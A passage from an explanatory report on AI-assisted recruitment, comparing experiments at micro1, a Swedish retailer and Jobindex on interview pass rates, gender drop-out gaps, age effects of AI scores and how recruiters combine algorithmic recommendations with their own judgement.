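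The evidence on gender comes from the survey mentioned earlier, in which 3.3% of applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey. The main results on offers and retention combine men and women.

The experiment can detect a large change in the gap between men's and women's offer rates, but not a small one. About 60% of applicants were women, so the margin of error on that change would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with an overall offer rate of about 9%.

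After the study ended, Jabarian became PSG's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory post.

### AI interview reports and the final interview

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the authors work. In the first, the experiment with 1,108 applicants discussed earlier, some recruiters saw a report on each applicant's AI interview, while others saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. Recruiters shortlisted 140 people, but only 108 attended the final interview with a hiring manager. If the absentees count as failures, about 46% of those chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of the others. Among those who attended, the figures were about 58% and 38%.

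In the second experiment, the platform randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to either the usual process or one that began with an AI interview. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen finalists from the AI group passed, compared with 12 from the other group, a difference of 20 percentage points that could be due to chance. The team estimated that up to 4.5 of those points could be because the recruiters using AI had more applicants to choose from.

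Only about a quarter of those invited completed the AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. If completion rates were about 24% for women and 25.5% for men, the impact ratio at this stage would be about 0.94. The experiment had too few finalists to show whether the later stages made up for this gap.

The AI's scores also favoured different people from those the résumé scores favoured. Aka and colleagues ranked candidates by each score. The third of candidates who gained most from the AI's ranking averaged 24 years old, with 2.7 years of experience, while the third who gained least averaged 27, with 5.6 years. This could help people with little work history, but an employer hiring from a wider range of ages would need to check how it affects older applicants.

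The experiments end at the final interview, so they don't show whether the people chosen with AI did the job better or stayed longer.

### Why the results differ

Whether the algorithm or the recruiter judges first can't explain the pattern by itself. At both the Swedish retailer and Jobindex, recruiters made their choices after the algorithm produced its list. Diversity fell at the retailer, but at Jobindex the recruiters' choices were more equal than the AI's.

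The quality of the recommendation explains more. If people partly follow a tool and partly their own judgement, the result should fall between what the two would produce separately. A biased tool will then make fair recruiters less fair, as in the University of Washington experiment, and managers who overrule a useful test will lose some of its benefit, as Hoffman and colleagues found. The ratio for contacts that Jobindex recruiters made from the AI's list was also in between, at 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the AI and 0.81 for recruiters working alone.

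The value of a recommendation also depends on what recruiters already know. Aka and colleagues used past data from micro1 to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often the prediction ranked someone who passed above someone who failed. Adding the AI interview raised that rate from 62% to 79% for junior jobs, where résumés contain little information, but only from 78% to 86% for other jobs.

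The Swedish result doesn't fit this account. The algorithm's list was balanced, and recruiters working without it had achieved more diversity, so a mixture of the two should not have done worse than both. The list must have changed how recruiters chose.

The results may differ because the recruiters had different kinds of discretion. At the Swedish retailer, they could only remove people from the list. At Jobindex, they could also add people from their own searches, and those additions had the highest ratio of women to men. The Swedish recruiters disproportionately rejected people with non-European-sounding names, but not women. Jobindex hid names, which would have prevented this pattern, and the Jobindex study looked only at gender, so the two results may not conflict.

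An employer with many vacancies could tell these explanations apart by randomly varying whether recruiters rate applicants before or after seeing the tool's scores, whether they see names, and whether they can add people the tool left out. It would need to record how many people from each group reach each stage, from invitation to offer.
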